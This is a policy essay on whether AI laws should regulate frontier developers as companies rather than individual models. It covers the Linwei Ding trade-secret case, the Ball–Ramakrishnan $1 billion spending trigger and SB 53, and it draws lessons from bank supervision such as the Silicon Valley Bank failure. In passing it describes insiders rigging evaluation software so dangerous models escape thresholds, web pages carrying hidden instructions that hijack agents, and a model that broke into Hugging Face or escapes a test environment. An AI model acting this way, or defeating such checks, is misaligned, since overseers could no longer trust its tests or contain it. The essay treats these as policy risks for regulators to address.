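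The best-known prosecution over AI secrets involves Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer. The U.S. Attorney's Office reports in *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage* that he uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential information to a personal account between about May 2022 and April 2023. During that time he discussed becoming chief technology officer of a Chinese company and began founding one of his own. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

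The files described Google's chips, its networking hardware and the software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer. They did not include model weights or, as far as the prosecutors' account shows, recipes for training a model. A law on the security of weights would not have covered them.

A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft. In August the judge threw out the espionage counts for lack of evidence that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, but left the trade secret theft convictions in place, as Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes a description of the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble".

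On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). He is appealing. The State Department has since sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

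If a disorganised thief could collect files for almost a year, a competent one might do much more damage. But the criminal case was about Ding's conduct, and prosecutors did not charge Google, which says it cooperated with them. The verdict did not require the company to protect its secrets better. US law gives companies some incentive to do so, since information counts as a trade secret only if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. Measures that are reasonable for protecting a commercial advantage may still be inadequate for protecting a method that would help a hostile state build dangerous models.

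Trade secret law is also weak against knowledge that departing employees carry in their heads. In August 2025 Elon Musk's company X.AI sued a former researcher, alleging that he had admitted stealing secrets about its Grok models to take to OpenAI (Bloomberg Law, *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says*, 2025). It then sued OpenAI too. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) reports that in June a judge dismissed the case against OpenAI for the second time, because asking a new employee about past work is not the same as encouraging theft. This is probably right as employment policy, since engineers could hardly change jobs otherwise, but it also means the law allows a good deal of leakage between developers.

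A legislature could widen a weights-security duty to cover any non-public information that would substantially help someone reproduce a covered model. That would protect the methods behind existing models, and perhaps files like those Ding took. It would miss methods that researchers have worked out but not yet used in a covered model, which may be the most valuable kind. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider a law that would regulate especially dangerous secrets directly, but they doubt that anyone could describe such secrets in advance, and the description might itself help an adversary. A general duty on the company to protect its research would cover unused methods without requiring the law to describe them.

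Some intruders may want a developer's chips rather than its models or methods. Stix and colleagues mention outsiders who break into a company's infrastructure and run hidden jobs there. An intruder could train their own model this way, and a rule about the developer's models would not apply to it.

### Staff who sabotage the safeguards

Ding took information, but an insider can also do damage without taking anything. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a hypothetical developer that fails to vet its employees and suffers sabotage of its safety-critical systems, or one where an insider secretly takes control of the process for detecting worrying behaviour in models. Stix and colleagues add another hypothetical case, in which an employee tampers with training data or evaluation metrics so that a hidden flaw persists from one generation of models to the next.

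Sabotage by an insider is a particular problem for model-level rules because those rules depend on tests. Suppose a law requires strong safeguards for any model that scores above 50 on a test of dangerous skills, and an insider alters the scoring software so that it reports 20 points too few. A model that should score 65 then scores 45, so the law doesn't require the safeguards. The developer has run the test, reported the result honestly and met every duty it knew about. The error also affects any later models it tests with the same software.

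A model-level duty could still guard against the sabotage of tests by requiring an independent evaluator to repeat important tests with separate software. It could also require the developer to protect the training data and evaluation tools for each covered model, much as it protects the weights. By contrast, background checks, limits on who can change shared systems and a team that looks for suspicious behaviour apply to people who may work on many models or on none. A law can use a model to trigger these measures, as the vetting rule does, but the duties themselves cover the firm.

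Prosecutors can already charge a saboteur under computer crime law, and a company can dismiss one under employment law. As in the trade secret cases, these remedies mostly apply after someone has found the culprit, and they don't require a developer to look for saboteurs.

### A check that disappears

In the last case on Ball and Ramakrishnan's list, the developer itself secretly or opaquely abolishes an important internal check. Suppose that in January a company dissolves the committee that must approve every release. If the law requires the committee's approval for each covered model, the company does not break the law until it releases its next model in June. By then, staff have used unreleased models and handled research secrets for five months without the committee's oversight. If the company had instead replaced the committee's members with people who never object, the approvals would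 have looked the same as before.

The closest recent cases are milder. In July 2026, Anthropic reduced the number of staff who could read its full Risk Reports, but it announced the change and followed its own procedure. OpenAI was not running its monitoring on the model that broke into Hugging Face that month, and it later said that it could have reacted sooner to prevent the hack, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports. A model-level rule could have required monitoring for every capable model under test, but it could not have covered Anthropic's change, which did not concern any particular model.

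Company law offers limited help, because boards are generally free to reorganise committees and directors owe their duties mainly to the company and its shareholders. A listed company may be liable for misleading investors if it tells them it has a safety body that it has in fact abolished, but it could usually avoid liability by telling them less. Employees might speak up, but Kwon and Casper caution that a whistleblower has to recognise the problem, understand why a regulator would care and accept a risk to their career even where the law protects them.

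Requiring a company to notify a regulator before weakening a safety body would address the problem more directly. The requirement would have to apply even in years when the company trained no new model.

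## The 2025 proposal to regulate large developers

If a duty is to continue through years without a new model, its trigger must also apply in those years. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan propose such a trigger in a paper published on 7 July 2025 by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. Ball, a writer on AI policy, had joined the White House science office by then, and Ramakrishnan is a law professor at Yale. They disagree about how far regulation should replace ordinary liability for accidents, and say they may also disagree about how strict AI rules should be, but they agree on which companies a statute should cover and which of their activities it should address.

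### From models to firms

Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that training compute is a poor proxy for danger, though they do not object to laws using proxies in general. No research had shown that models above 10^26 operations were especially likely to cause a catastrophe, and most supporters of SB 1047 defended the figure as a rough way to cover the generation after GPT-4. The link between compute and danger is weaker still because some small models match larger ones and people disagree about which operations to count. They add that nobody has found another technical property of models that works better.

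They then argue that much of the risk depends on what the developer does after release. A drug that has left the factory rarely becomes more dangerous because of the manufacturer's later decisions, but a failure inside a bank can make a safe financial product risky overnight. They think a widely used AI system is more like the financial product. Someone may find a new jailbreak, or hide instructions on a web page that hijack any agent reading it. If hundreds of millions of people and businesses rely on the system, such an attack could do great harm even if the model has no catastrophic abilities of its own. The harm depends partly on how well the developer monitors and repairs the system, which testing the model before release can't establish.

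The comparison with drugs does fit open-weight models quite well. Once a developer has published a model's weights, it can't recall or repair the copies that other people hold. The decision to publish is therefore the developer's last chance to prevent harm from that model, and a regulator would want that particular model assessed before its weights are published.

Accident law offers some independent support for focusing on developers' conduct. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Ramakrishnan argues that products liability, which concerns defective products, would miss some serious routes to harm, such as a model that escapes from a developer's internal test environment, because the developer has not sold anything. Negligence, which concerns careless behaviour, can cover those cases as well as harm from released models.

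The remaining premise is that firms change more slowly than models. Two lists drawn up about a year apart support it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) listed notable frontier models as of March 2025, and the American ones came from Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. Ramakrishnan names the same five developers as examples of the companies that dominate the frontier in 2026. By then, the models on the earlier list, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3, had successors.

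Spending can change much faster than the list of companies. A company that spends $250 million this year and doubles its budget annually will reach $1 billion in two years. A legislature would therefore have to update a spending threshold too, though a company's budget would probably be easier to follow than changes in training methods.

These premises support two separate changes, and a legislature could make either without the other. It has reason to change what triggers regulation if training compute is a poor proxy and the leading firms are easy to identify. If risk depends on a firm's continuing conduct, that is a reason to change what the duties apply to.

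### A trigger of $1 billion a year

Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample statute covers any person or company that spent more than $1 billion on "covered artificial intelligence research and development" in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one. The phrase means developing or training advanced models on large and varied data, with the express or foreseeable aim of producing a model that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks and adapt or reason at least as well as a typical person. They offer the wording only as an illustration.

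This company-level trigger still describes a model, but the description only has to separate general-purpose AI from, say, software that reads medical scans. It can therefore be much rougher than a test of which models are dangerous.

The leading American developers are probably well above the threshold. Ramakrishnan cites a Bloomberg report from April 2026 that put AI spending by big US technology companies at more than $700 billion for the year. Much of that money presumably pays for data centres that serve customers, which the sample definition would not count. But even if only 1% went to covered research, split equally among five companies, each would be spending $1.4 billion.

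It is harder to say which Chinese developers would reach the threshold of $1 billion a year. Alibaba, which publishes the weights of many of its models, announced in February 2025 that it would spend about $53 billion on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years. That is nearly $18 billion a year, so Alibaba would be covered if about 6% of it went to covered research. DeepSeek, which also publishes weights, said in 2024 that the final training run of its V3 model cost about $5.6 million. The threshold is almost 180 times that amount. But DeepSeek's figure left out earlier research and experiments, and a regulator would need the company's accounts to know its annual total.

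Accounting rules could also decide who is covered. Suppose a developer buys $2.4 billion of chips that will last four years and uses half of them for covered research. If the law counts money when the company pays it, $1.2 billion counts in the first year and nothing in the next three. If the law spreads the cost over the life of the chips, $300 million counts each year, and the purchase alone never puts the developer over the threshold. Accountants routinely handle such questions, which gives a spending threshold an advantage over a count of training operations, but the statute would have to choose a method.

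The sample wording can also stop covering a company once its spending falls. A developer that spends $1.2 billion in 2026 and $100 million in each of the next two years has no duties in 2028, even if millions of people still use its models. A drafter could fix this by keeping a company covered while its models are still widely used.

Ball and Ramakrishnan leave the dollar amount open and suggest that a law could count only spending on compute. They also mention combining tests, so that a company would have to meet both or either. To see how much this matters, consider three invented companies:

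- The startup spends $300 million a year on AI research, has no revenue, and has trained one model with 2 × 10^26 operations.
- The laboratory spends $6 billion a year on AI research and earns $10 billion, but has trained every model with fewer than 10^26 operations.
- The retailer earns $40 billion and spends $50 million a year adapting a model that it rents.

| Trigger | Startup | Laboratory | Retailer |
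| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| More than $1 billion a year on AI research | Not covered | Covered | Not covered |
| Has trained a model above 10^26 operations | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Revenue above $500 million | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
| Research spending *or* a model above the line | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
| Research spending *and* a model above the line | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
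| Revenue *and* a model above the line | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

A law that requires both tests misses all three companies. The laboratory is the most worrying omission, and such a company is easy to imagine, since Anthropic has disclosed that it trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10^26 operations. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), most of SB 53's duties work this way, applying only to companies that pass both a compute test and a revenue test.

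Revenue is a weaker guide than research spending, because a company can raise billions from investors and train a powerful model before it sells anything. Lawfare defends SB 53's revenue line as a way to put the duties on the companies with the most powerful systems, and notes that some basic duties apply before a developer has any revenue. The line's history suggests other motives too. An analysis for the California State Assembly says a committee added a $100 million test to avoid overburdening smaller startups. A later Assembly analysis lists the increase to $500 million among changes that answered the bill's opponents.

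Ball and Ramakrishnan accept, as an intermediate step, a design in which one model trained with 10^26 operations, or with $100 million of compute, would trigger duties for the whole developer. Counting compute would matter less than under SB 1047, because if a company had one model at 5 × 10^26 operations, the law would cover the company and nobody would have to count the operations behind its other models. Disputes would arise only over companies whose largest model is near the threshold. But a trigger based on operations alone would still not cover the laboratory.

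### Reporting without defining a new model

If a law requires disclosures with each new model, somebody has to decide what counts as new. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that covered developers report at regular intervals instead. In each report, the company would disclose whether it had discovered major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies in any model or system it was training, storing or deploying, and what tests and precautions it had used. This would include finished models that the company had not yet deployed.

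If each weekly update raised a model's score on a dangerous task by 1%, a quarterly report would cover a total increase of about 14%, whether or not any update counted as a "new" model.

Between reports, a company would also have to disclose any major decision likely to substantially increase capability or the risk of severe harm, since it might make such a decision the day after filing. The requirement would apply whether the company called the decision a new release, a change to an existing model or a new form of training.

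Somebody must still decide which gains are substantial. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that capabilities will remain hard to measure, but they regard this as a real feature of the technology, whereas the boundary between two models matters only because the law refers to it. Regular reports also limit the effect of a mistake. If a developer wrongly treats a change as minor, a quarterly rule delays disclosure by about three months, while under a rule that applies only to new models, the developer might never disclose the change.

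Anthropic's Risk Reports follow a similar pattern. Under any duty to report discoveries, a company that doesn't look will have nothing to report. Requiring companies to list their tests reduces this weakness, because readers can then see when a company has done little testing.

The other worked example concerns *model specs*, documents that set out how a model or system should behave in important situations. Ball and Ramakrishnan would require every model or system that a covered developer offers to the public to have a current, published spec. The developer could write a single spec for all of them or several specs. If it has twelve models under one spec and adds a thirteenth that should behave the same way, it doesn't need to change the spec. If the thirteenth is a security tool that should answer questions the others refuse, the developer must amend the spec or publish another.

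This works because the duty covers every model the developer offers, so the developer never has to separate new models from old ones. It also takes very little work to extend an existing document to another model. But a developer could not repeat more demanding work, such as months of biological testing, after every small change, so it would again have to decide which changes justified repeating it.

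### How strict the duties might be

A company-level trigger is compatible with either light or strict regulation, and Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a wide range of duties without endorsing any. At a minimum, a law could require developers to disclose their riskiest activities, including safety testing and high-stakes internal use. A stricter law could require a plan for managing risks, a chief risk officer who reports directly to the board, or independent auditors for especially risky decisions. The strictest version would resemble nuclear regulation, with operating licences for each site, continuous inspections and security clearances for staff.

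Ball opposed SB 1047 in 2024, but by September 2025, when he spoke to the podcast host Robert Wiblin, he supported SB 53, partly because of the abilities of reasoning models. He still opposed large steps, arguing that early regulation can commit a country to an approach that is hard to change.

In *What Should Be Done* (June 2026), Ball again argues for regulating the developer as an entity, adding that future models may change in real time and differ between users. He now also wants expert private auditors to check whether developers follow their own safety frameworks and to examine how developers govern the use of AI to build better AI. The government could license the auditors, then either require the largest developers to get certificates or reward those that did, for example with some protection from liability. His April 2025 proposal for private governance was voluntary, so compulsory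 certificates would go considerably further.

Ball prefers private auditors partly because they can pay experts more and obtain computing power faster than a government agency can. He concedes that auditors would at first check companies against the companies' own rules, but argues that nobody else yet knows how to write better ones. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) insists that the government approve any private auditors and keep the authority to act when they fail. Ball's licensing idea could meet the first condition, but the second would require an agency with its own powers.

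Ball also has an interest in the outcome. *OpenAI hires Trump's AI architect and Google's Shazeer* (Dina, 2026) reports that OpenAI hired him that month to lead a new policy team. He presents the proposal as his own, not OpenAI's, and discloses an affiliation with Fathom, which calls such auditors "independent verification organizations".

Ramakrishnan has changed his mind about when to regulate. In a 2024 newspaper article, he suggested that detailed rules might be premature because highly dangerous capabilities had not yet emerged, and that the law should build on liability instead. He now writes that such capabilities are emerging and that regulation before harm occurs is "urgently required". He still thinks liability has a role, but he worries that it discourages developers from investigating harms they may have caused, since the evidence could help someone sue them.

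Liability also works poorly when the damage exceeds what a company can pay. A developer worth $50 billion loses no more from a $200 billion judgment than from a $50 billion one. If it expects to lose everything, it may take bigger risks to try to earn enough to survive. These problems come from the developer's incentives and finances, so a better definition of a model would not solve them. Neither author has abandoned the company-level approach, and Ramakrishnan's article cites the 2025 paper for the range of possible rules.

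### Small developers with capable models

Three weeks before the Carnegie paper appeared, Bommasani and colleagues had advised against generic developer-level thresholds. They argued that such thresholds could miss small companies, such as DeepSeek, that build influential and potentially risky models. Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI might also look small by a conventional measure such as headcount. The same thresholds could cover huge companies in other industries that were only trying out AI.

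The second half of this objection does not apply to the $1 billion trigger, which counts only spending on general-purpose AI research and so would not cover the retailer in the table. Bommasani and colleagues direct their warning at "customary" measures that ignore the specifics of the AI industry, and a company-wide revenue test is closer to that description. *More on SB 53*, a critique written before that bill passed, cites an estimate that about 9,100 US companies had sales above $500 million in 2024. SB 53 excludes most of them only because it also requires a company to have trained, or begun training, a frontier model.

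The objection about small developers is harder to answer. A company could spend $900 million a year, train several models above 10^26 operations at $100 million each, and remain outside the sample statute. Lowering the threshold to $200 million would cover that company, but it would also cover more of the young firms the threshold is meant to exempt.

DeepSeek is also a problem for compute thresholds. The Carnegie Endowment points out that DeepSeek's latest models in 2025 were below 10^26 operations but not necessarily free of risk. A law that covered developers meeting either test might therefore still miss the company. Bommasani and colleagues see more promise in thresholds based on risk evaluations or on a model's effects after release. They acknowledge that evaluators must first agree on trustworthy tests, and that the developer of an open model may not know how people use it. An American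 law could cover a foreign developer that publishes its weights, but it would be hard to enforce because inspectors could not easily enter the developer's offices.

Spending only partly meets their criteria for a good threshold. A company can forecast its spending, but comparing spending across companies is harder, because one may rent chips that another owns, or pay much lower salaries for similar work. Outsiders may also be unable to separate covered research from the rest of a company's budget. Bommasani and colleagues cite an earlier AI rule in New York to warn that many companies may conclude a rule doesn't cover them if the decision is theirs alone. A spending threshold would work better if the regulator could inspect the accounts of companies that say they fall below it.

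### Splitting companies and outsourcing research

A company that spends $2.4 billion could try to avoid the threshold by dividing its research among three subsidiaries that each spend $800 million. The sample wording has no rule for adding their spending together, though Ball and Ramakrishnan say elsewhere that the law could treat closely related companies as a group. They point out that courts can sometimes look behind a company to its owners, labour law can treat linked firms as a single employer, and banking law has tests for whether one company controls another. They also expect attempts to avoid the threshold to be obvious, because so few companies can credibly claim to be at the frontier.

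That answer works well for subsidiaries but less well for deals between separate companies. Ramakrishnan notes that several leading developers work closely with large cloud providers. If a provider invested in a developer and sold it computing at half price, computing worth $1.6 billion would appear in the developer's accounts as $800 million. A statute could address this by valuing computing at market prices.

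*More on SB 53* raises the related concern that thresholds can favour large buyers who outsource the regulated activity to smaller, exempt firms. A spending test could limit this if it counted commissioned research. A company that paid five startups $300 million each to develop models would then count as having spent $1.5 billion, even though each startup was below the threshold. Brookings reports similar fears that companies will arrange their operations to stay under SB 53's revenue threshold.

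### When dangerous capabilities spread

Ball and Ramakrishnan take more seriously the objection that models well behind the frontier may become dangerous. Ho and colleagues estimate that the compute needed to train a given capability falls by a factor of six each year. At that rate, and with steady compute prices, a capability that costs $600 million to train today would cost about $17 million in two years. A company could then reproduce it with a small fraction of the spending that triggers the rules.

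Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that entity-based regulation may not be adequate in that situation, and that they have no very good answer. They still think it would be necessary, because the newest models would pose new risks that governments would need to learn about. If only a manageable number of firms behind the frontier posed a particular danger, a second company-level scheme with a lower threshold might cover them. If the capability spread more widely, governments might consider strict controls on possessing and using powerful models, but these could threaten personal liberty and might not work without close international cooperation. They are more confident about investing in defences for critical infrastructure.

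Ball's *What Should Be Done* (2026) cites falling compute requirements as a reason not to base thresholds on models, and says the capabilities of Anthropic's Mythos will also become much cheaper to reproduce. But cheaper training also limits company-level rules, because it lets small companies reach those capabilities without crossing a spending threshold. Such rules may give governments early warning of a danger, as defenders of compute thresholds hoped their tests would, but governments would need other measures to deal with the danger once it spread. *More on SB 53* quotes a finding by California's legislature, included in the bill, that smaller developers might pose catastrophic risks in future and require further legislation.

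### Newcomers and incumbents

A high spending threshold should protect startups from the cost of compliance, and Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that it would make regulation less likely to concentrate the market. But a threshold can also discourage companies from growing past it. *More on SB 53* gives the example of French firms, which face extra rules once they have 50 employees, and raises the concern that such effects leave fewer companies able to challenge the largest ones.

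The strength of this effect depends on the duties. If compliance costs $10 million a year, a developer that has just passed $1 billion in research spending pays about 1% of its budget, which is unlikely to stop it growing. A rule that delays releases could cost much more because, as Ball observes in *What Should Be Done*, developers recover a significant part of a model's cost in the first few months after release, before competitors catch up.

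Certificates could hurt small developers even if the law exempts them. Ball expects few large corporations would use models from an uncertified developer, and he expects such a developer would struggle to find insurance. He sees this as a way to make the scheme effective without making it compulsory. But a startup below the threshold would also lack a certificate unless it could apply for one, and it might not be able to afford an audit designed for a much larger company. Licensed auditors could offer smaller developers a cheaper, voluntary assessment, though customers would have to accept it.

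## Bank regulation as the precedent for regulating companies

Ball and Ramakrishnan's main precedent for regulating the developer is finance, where products change quickly and many rules depend on firm size. Governments have also drawn on financial regulation. New York chose a financial regulator to oversee its frontier AI law, and a federal plan would use examiners like those of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. Much evidence has also accumulated in finance since 2010 about what happens when a law singles out large firms, and some of it is discouraging.

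### Why regulators supervise the whole bank

A bank can fail by using ordinary deposits, which customers can withdraw at any time, to buy government bonds, which are among the safest investments. Suppose a bank has $92 million of deposits and $8 million of its owners' money, which is its *capital*. It lends $60 million to businesses and puts $40 million into ten-year government bonds that pay 2% a year. If interest rates rise to 5%, the bonds will sell for only about $31 million. The bank can still get its $40 million back by waiting ten years, as long as its depositors stay. But if enough of them leave at once that it has to sell all the bonds, it loses about $9 million, which is more than its capital, and it can't repay everyone. A pension fund that held the same bonds and owed nobody money for ten years could wait to be repaid in full.

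An inspector who examined the bonds and the deposits separately would miss this danger. *Entity-based vs activity-based regulation* (Borio, Claessens and Tarashev 2022), by economists at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, starts from such combinations of activities. It calls a rule *activity-based* if it constrains one activity on its own, such as an operational standard for payment services that applies regardless of what else the provider does. An *entity-based* rule constrains a combination of activities within one firm. Examples include minimum capital requirements, which limit how much a bank can lend with other people's money.

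By their criterion, an activity-based rule is better when an activity can break down even if the firms performing it stay healthy, and a regulator can control the activity without looking at the rest of the firm. An entity-based rule is better when a firm's failure would bring down the activities it performs. The two can also reinforce each other, as when a regulator limits the size of a mortgage relative to the home's value and separately requires the bank to hold enough capital.

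Borio and colleagues classify a rule by what it constrains, regardless of which firms it covers. A rule requiring any company that spends more than $1 billion to test each new model would therefore count as activity-based if each test covers only one model. Their criterion supports company-wide duties for AI developers, but it doesn't show that spending is a good way to decide which developers should have those duties.

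They treat size as a separate matter. They argue that both kinds of rule should be stricter for firms that matter more to the whole financial system, even if this puts large firms at a disadvantage. A bank's total assets are a reasonable guide to how much damage its failure would do. Research spending is a weaker guide for AI, because a developer that spends little can still publish a dangerous model.

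### The same criterion for an AI developer

Misuse of a released model mostly calls for the equivalent of an activity-based rule. A model that gives a stranger usable instructions for making a pathogen can lead to harm even if its developer is otherwise well run. A regulator can require tests and filters for that model without examining the rest of the company.

Other dangers resemble the bank's combination of bonds and deposits. Several AI tools can together double the pace of research even if none would alone, and one corrupted piece of scoring software can spoil the tests of every model. These dangers require entity-based rules. Preventing the theft of model weights seems to require both kinds of rules, and the developers' own frameworks use both.

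The criterion's concept of "failure" fits AI less well. Borio and colleagues use the word to mean insolvency, or any disruption to a firm that could threaten financial stability. An outage at a developer that hundreds of millions of people rely on would be a similar disruption. But a developer can be profitable, run smoothly and still be dangerous, for example if it lets a misaligned model carry out the company's research. An AI regulator would have to watch for a breakdown in the company's controls, which is harder to detect than insolvency.

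The closest comparison to a company like Google in Borio and colleagues' paper is with large technology companies that offer payments. Finance is a small part of their business, but they may dominate a market. Borio and colleagues suggest that these companies may need to move their financial work into separate subsidiaries, so that regulators can supervise it without imposing financial rules on the rest of the business. Regulators would also have to make sure that problems at the parent company didn't bring down the subsidiary. A law could require Google to separate its frontier AI research in the same way, though this would be difficult if the researchers share data centres and code with the rest of the company. Borio and colleagues acknowledge a similar difficulty in finance, where separation might undermine the business model.

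### A size line and the bank below it

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the main US response to the 2008 financial crisis, required stricter standards for bank holding companies with at least $50 billion in assets, including stress tests and plans for an orderly failure. Banks already reported their assets, so it was clear which ones the law covered. But the same threshold covered both a simple regional lender with $51 billion and a global bank with $2 trillion.

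In May 2018 Congress raised the threshold from $50 billion to $250 billion. It let the Federal Reserve apply stricter standards to banks with between $100 billion and $250 billion, and in 2019 the Fed adopted a lighter set of rules for most of them. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect a company-level trigger to need less updating than a model-level one. But banks had not grown fivefold in eight years when Congress raised their threshold. Congress had changed its mind about which banks needed strict rules, and it could do the same with a spending threshold for AI.

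Silicon Valley Bank had about $210 billion in assets at the end of 2022, four times the original threshold but below the new one. It had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, and it failed in March 2023 much as the invented bank did. On 9 March alone, customers tried to withdraw $42 billion.

The Federal Reserve's own review (2023), published seven weeks later, blamed the bank's directors and managers for failing to manage their risks. It also blamed Fed supervisors for not fully appreciating how vulnerable the bank was becoming as it grew, and for doing too little about the problems they did find. bankregblog's *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank* quotes another main finding, that a change in supervisory policy had "impeded effective supervision by reducing standards". The Fed's framework for grouping banks had treated the bank as less important, but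 according to Blockworks' *Supervision Board Says Fed Dropped the Ball on SVB Oversight*, Michael Barr, who led the review, wrote that its failure had consequences for the wider system that the framework had not contemplated.

How much looser rules contributed to SVB's failure is still disputed. American Action Forum's *A Mea Culpa from the Fed* puts more weight on inflation and the Fed's own tightening of financial conditions. In 2026 the Fed hired an outside firm, Starling, to review the failure again. According to Law360's *Fed 'Risk Aversion' Contributed To SVB's Failure, Report Says*, Starling initially blamed a culture of risk aversion and scattered decision-making among supervisors, not deregulation. These findings are not strong evidence about the role of deregulation because they were based on three earlier government reviews, as Campbell (2026) reports in *SVB report explores existing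 record, leaves new insights for later*. A June letter to the Fed, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), questioned Starling's connections to the official who designed the 2019 changes.

It is much less disputed that supervisors found many problems but failed to get the bank to fix the most important one. Blockworks reports that the bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it collapsed, about three times as many as its peers. EconoTimes' *BIS publishes speech on failures in Silicon Valley Bank oversight* (2026) says supervisors raised 54 matters before the failure but never ordered the bank to change the securities holdings that contributed to it. Starling's second report, of 30 November 2026, found that supervisors had known of major weaknesses months beforehand, according to 中财网's *美联储报告揭SVB利率风险监管失职根源* (2026). An AI regulator with full access to a developer could make the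 same mistake, collecting dozens of minor findings while the company continued its riskiest activity.

The bank's growth made it harder to supervise. McMurray reports in *Did "inadequate talent" lead to the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank?* that the Fed set up a new team to oversee the bank in 2021, and that one member told Starling the bank's risk staff had "inadequate talent or expertise". A company that grows quickly can cross a threshold before its own staff or its supervisors are ready for the stricter rules. Leading AI developers can grow at least as fast, so a regulator would do well to get to know them before they reach the spending threshold.

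### Designating firms one at a time

Dodd-Frank took a different approach to non-bank financial companies. It created the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a group of regulators led by the Treasury secretary, and let it designate any such company whose distress could threaten the country's financial stability. The Fed would then supervise that company under stricter standards. The council had to consider ten factors, including the company's borrowing, its links to other large firms and its reliance on short-term funding. It designated four companies.

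One of these was the insurer MetLife, which the council designated in December 2014. MetLife sued, and in March 2016 a federal judge struck the designation down. Insurance Journal's *Judge Calls FSOC Review of MetLife ‘Fatally Flawed;’ Government Vows Appeal* (2016) reports that the council had not analysed how vulnerable MetLife was to financial distress. The court also held that the council should have considered the costs of designation and followed its own guidance, according to Hughes Hubbard's *Risk is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2016). The government appealed but later dropped the case.

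An agency that designated AI developers individually could face the same challenge. It would struggle to estimate the probability that a particular company will cause a catastrophe of a kind that has never happened, and weighing that probability against the cost of supervision would be even harder. A numerical threshold in the statute avoids this problem because the agency only has to show that the company meets it.

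GE Capital, the finance arm of General Electric, ended its designation another way, by shrinking. When the council designated it in July 2013, it was the largest issuer of US commercial paper, a form of short-term debt that investors can quickly stop buying. FSOC's *Basis for the Financial Stability Oversight Council’s Rescission of Its Determination* (2016) reports that GE Capital disposed of about $272 billion of assets, more than halved its total assets and reduced its commercial paper from $43 billion to $5 billion. The council rescinded the designation on 28 June 2016.

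Designation may well have played a part in GE Capital's decision to shrink. The company gave four main reasons for leaving these businesses, including favourable market conditions and a closer fit with General Electric's industrial work. Designation was not among them, but from early 2015 the company was meeting officials to discuss how its plans might reduce the risk it posed. Lincoln Daily News' *MetLife's 'too big to fail' tag is 'arbitrary, capricious'* reports that MetLife had said it was considering a break-up to shed its designation.

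Whatever its motives, GE Capital had largely given up the short-term borrowing that worried the council. A regulator should want that kind of change, which is quite different from dividing a company on paper. A trigger of $1 billion in research spending doesn't distinguish between the two. It would release a developer that moved $300 million of training to a partner, even if the same people trained the same models. A regulator that designated companies by risk could take account of that, and could also release a developer that had really stopped its most dangerous work.

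Some of what GE Capital gave up continued elsewhere, including $87 billion of assets that went with its consumer lending business, Synchrony. The IMF (2014) illustrates the general problem that a rule for one type of firm misses an activity that moves to another type of firm, and a rule for one activity misses firms that switch to a different activity. AI rules have both gaps, since developers can outsource research or change their training methods.

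The Financial Stability Oversight Council has not designated a firm in over a decade, and the last designated firms lost the label during President Trump's first term, as American Banker's *FSOC guidance sets 'very high' bar for nonbank designation* notes. CIGFO's *Audit of the Financial Stability Oversight Council’s Designation of Nonbank Financial Companies* (2026) found that the council's designations committee did not meet between December 2019 and July 2024, although its charter required quarterly meetings. The council explained that it had not selected any company for designation and that other committees were watching for risks.

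Policy has also changed with the administration. According to Debevoise's *Back to the Future* (2026), a March 2026 proposal would replace the Biden administration's framework and largely restore the one from the first Trump administration. Under the proposal, the council would designate a company only if rules on activities could not address the threat (the U.S. Treasury Department's *Financial Stability Oversight Council Issues Proposed Guidance on Nonbank Financial Company Designations*). The proposal was not yet final by the July audit. Outside banking, then, US financial regulators are moving away from the approach that Ball and Ramakrishnan recommend for AI. Size thresholds for banks have been more stable, although Congress changed the main one.

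### Drugs and drug factories

Ball and Ramakrishnan contrast banks with drugs, which regulators approve one at a time. But the US Food and Drug Administration also inspects drug factories, often before approving a drug and periodically afterwards. If a factory breaks the manufacturing rules, its drugs are legally "adulterated" even when no test has found anything wrong with them.

Factory rules matter because a safe design doesn't guarantee a safe batch. In 2018 manufacturers recalled versions of valsartan, an established blood-pressure drug, after tests found a probable carcinogen in them. A supplier had changed how it made the active ingredient. Such a change can make later batches dangerous without affecting pills already made.

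Developers revise their models and safeguards much more often than drug companies change their factories, so the case for inspecting the company is at least as strong in AI. That doesn't make product approval unnecessary, since the FDA would not let a company with an excellent factory sell an untested drug. Drug regulation starts from the product and bank regulation from the company, but each has ended up covering both. In finance, consumer protection laws apply to particular financial products, as Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge.

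### What bank supervisors can measure

Bank regulators in most large economies use broadly the same measure of capital. They multiply each asset by a weight for its risk and compare the total with the bank's capital. Under the standard weights, government bonds usually count for nothing and an ordinary business loan counts in full. The invented bank's weighted assets are therefore

(0 × $40 million) + (1 × $60 million) = $60 million,

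and its capital is 8/60, or about 13%, of that total. The basic international minimum is 8%. The bank passes comfortably and then fails, because these weights mainly reflect the chance that borrowers won't repay, not the effect of higher interest rates.

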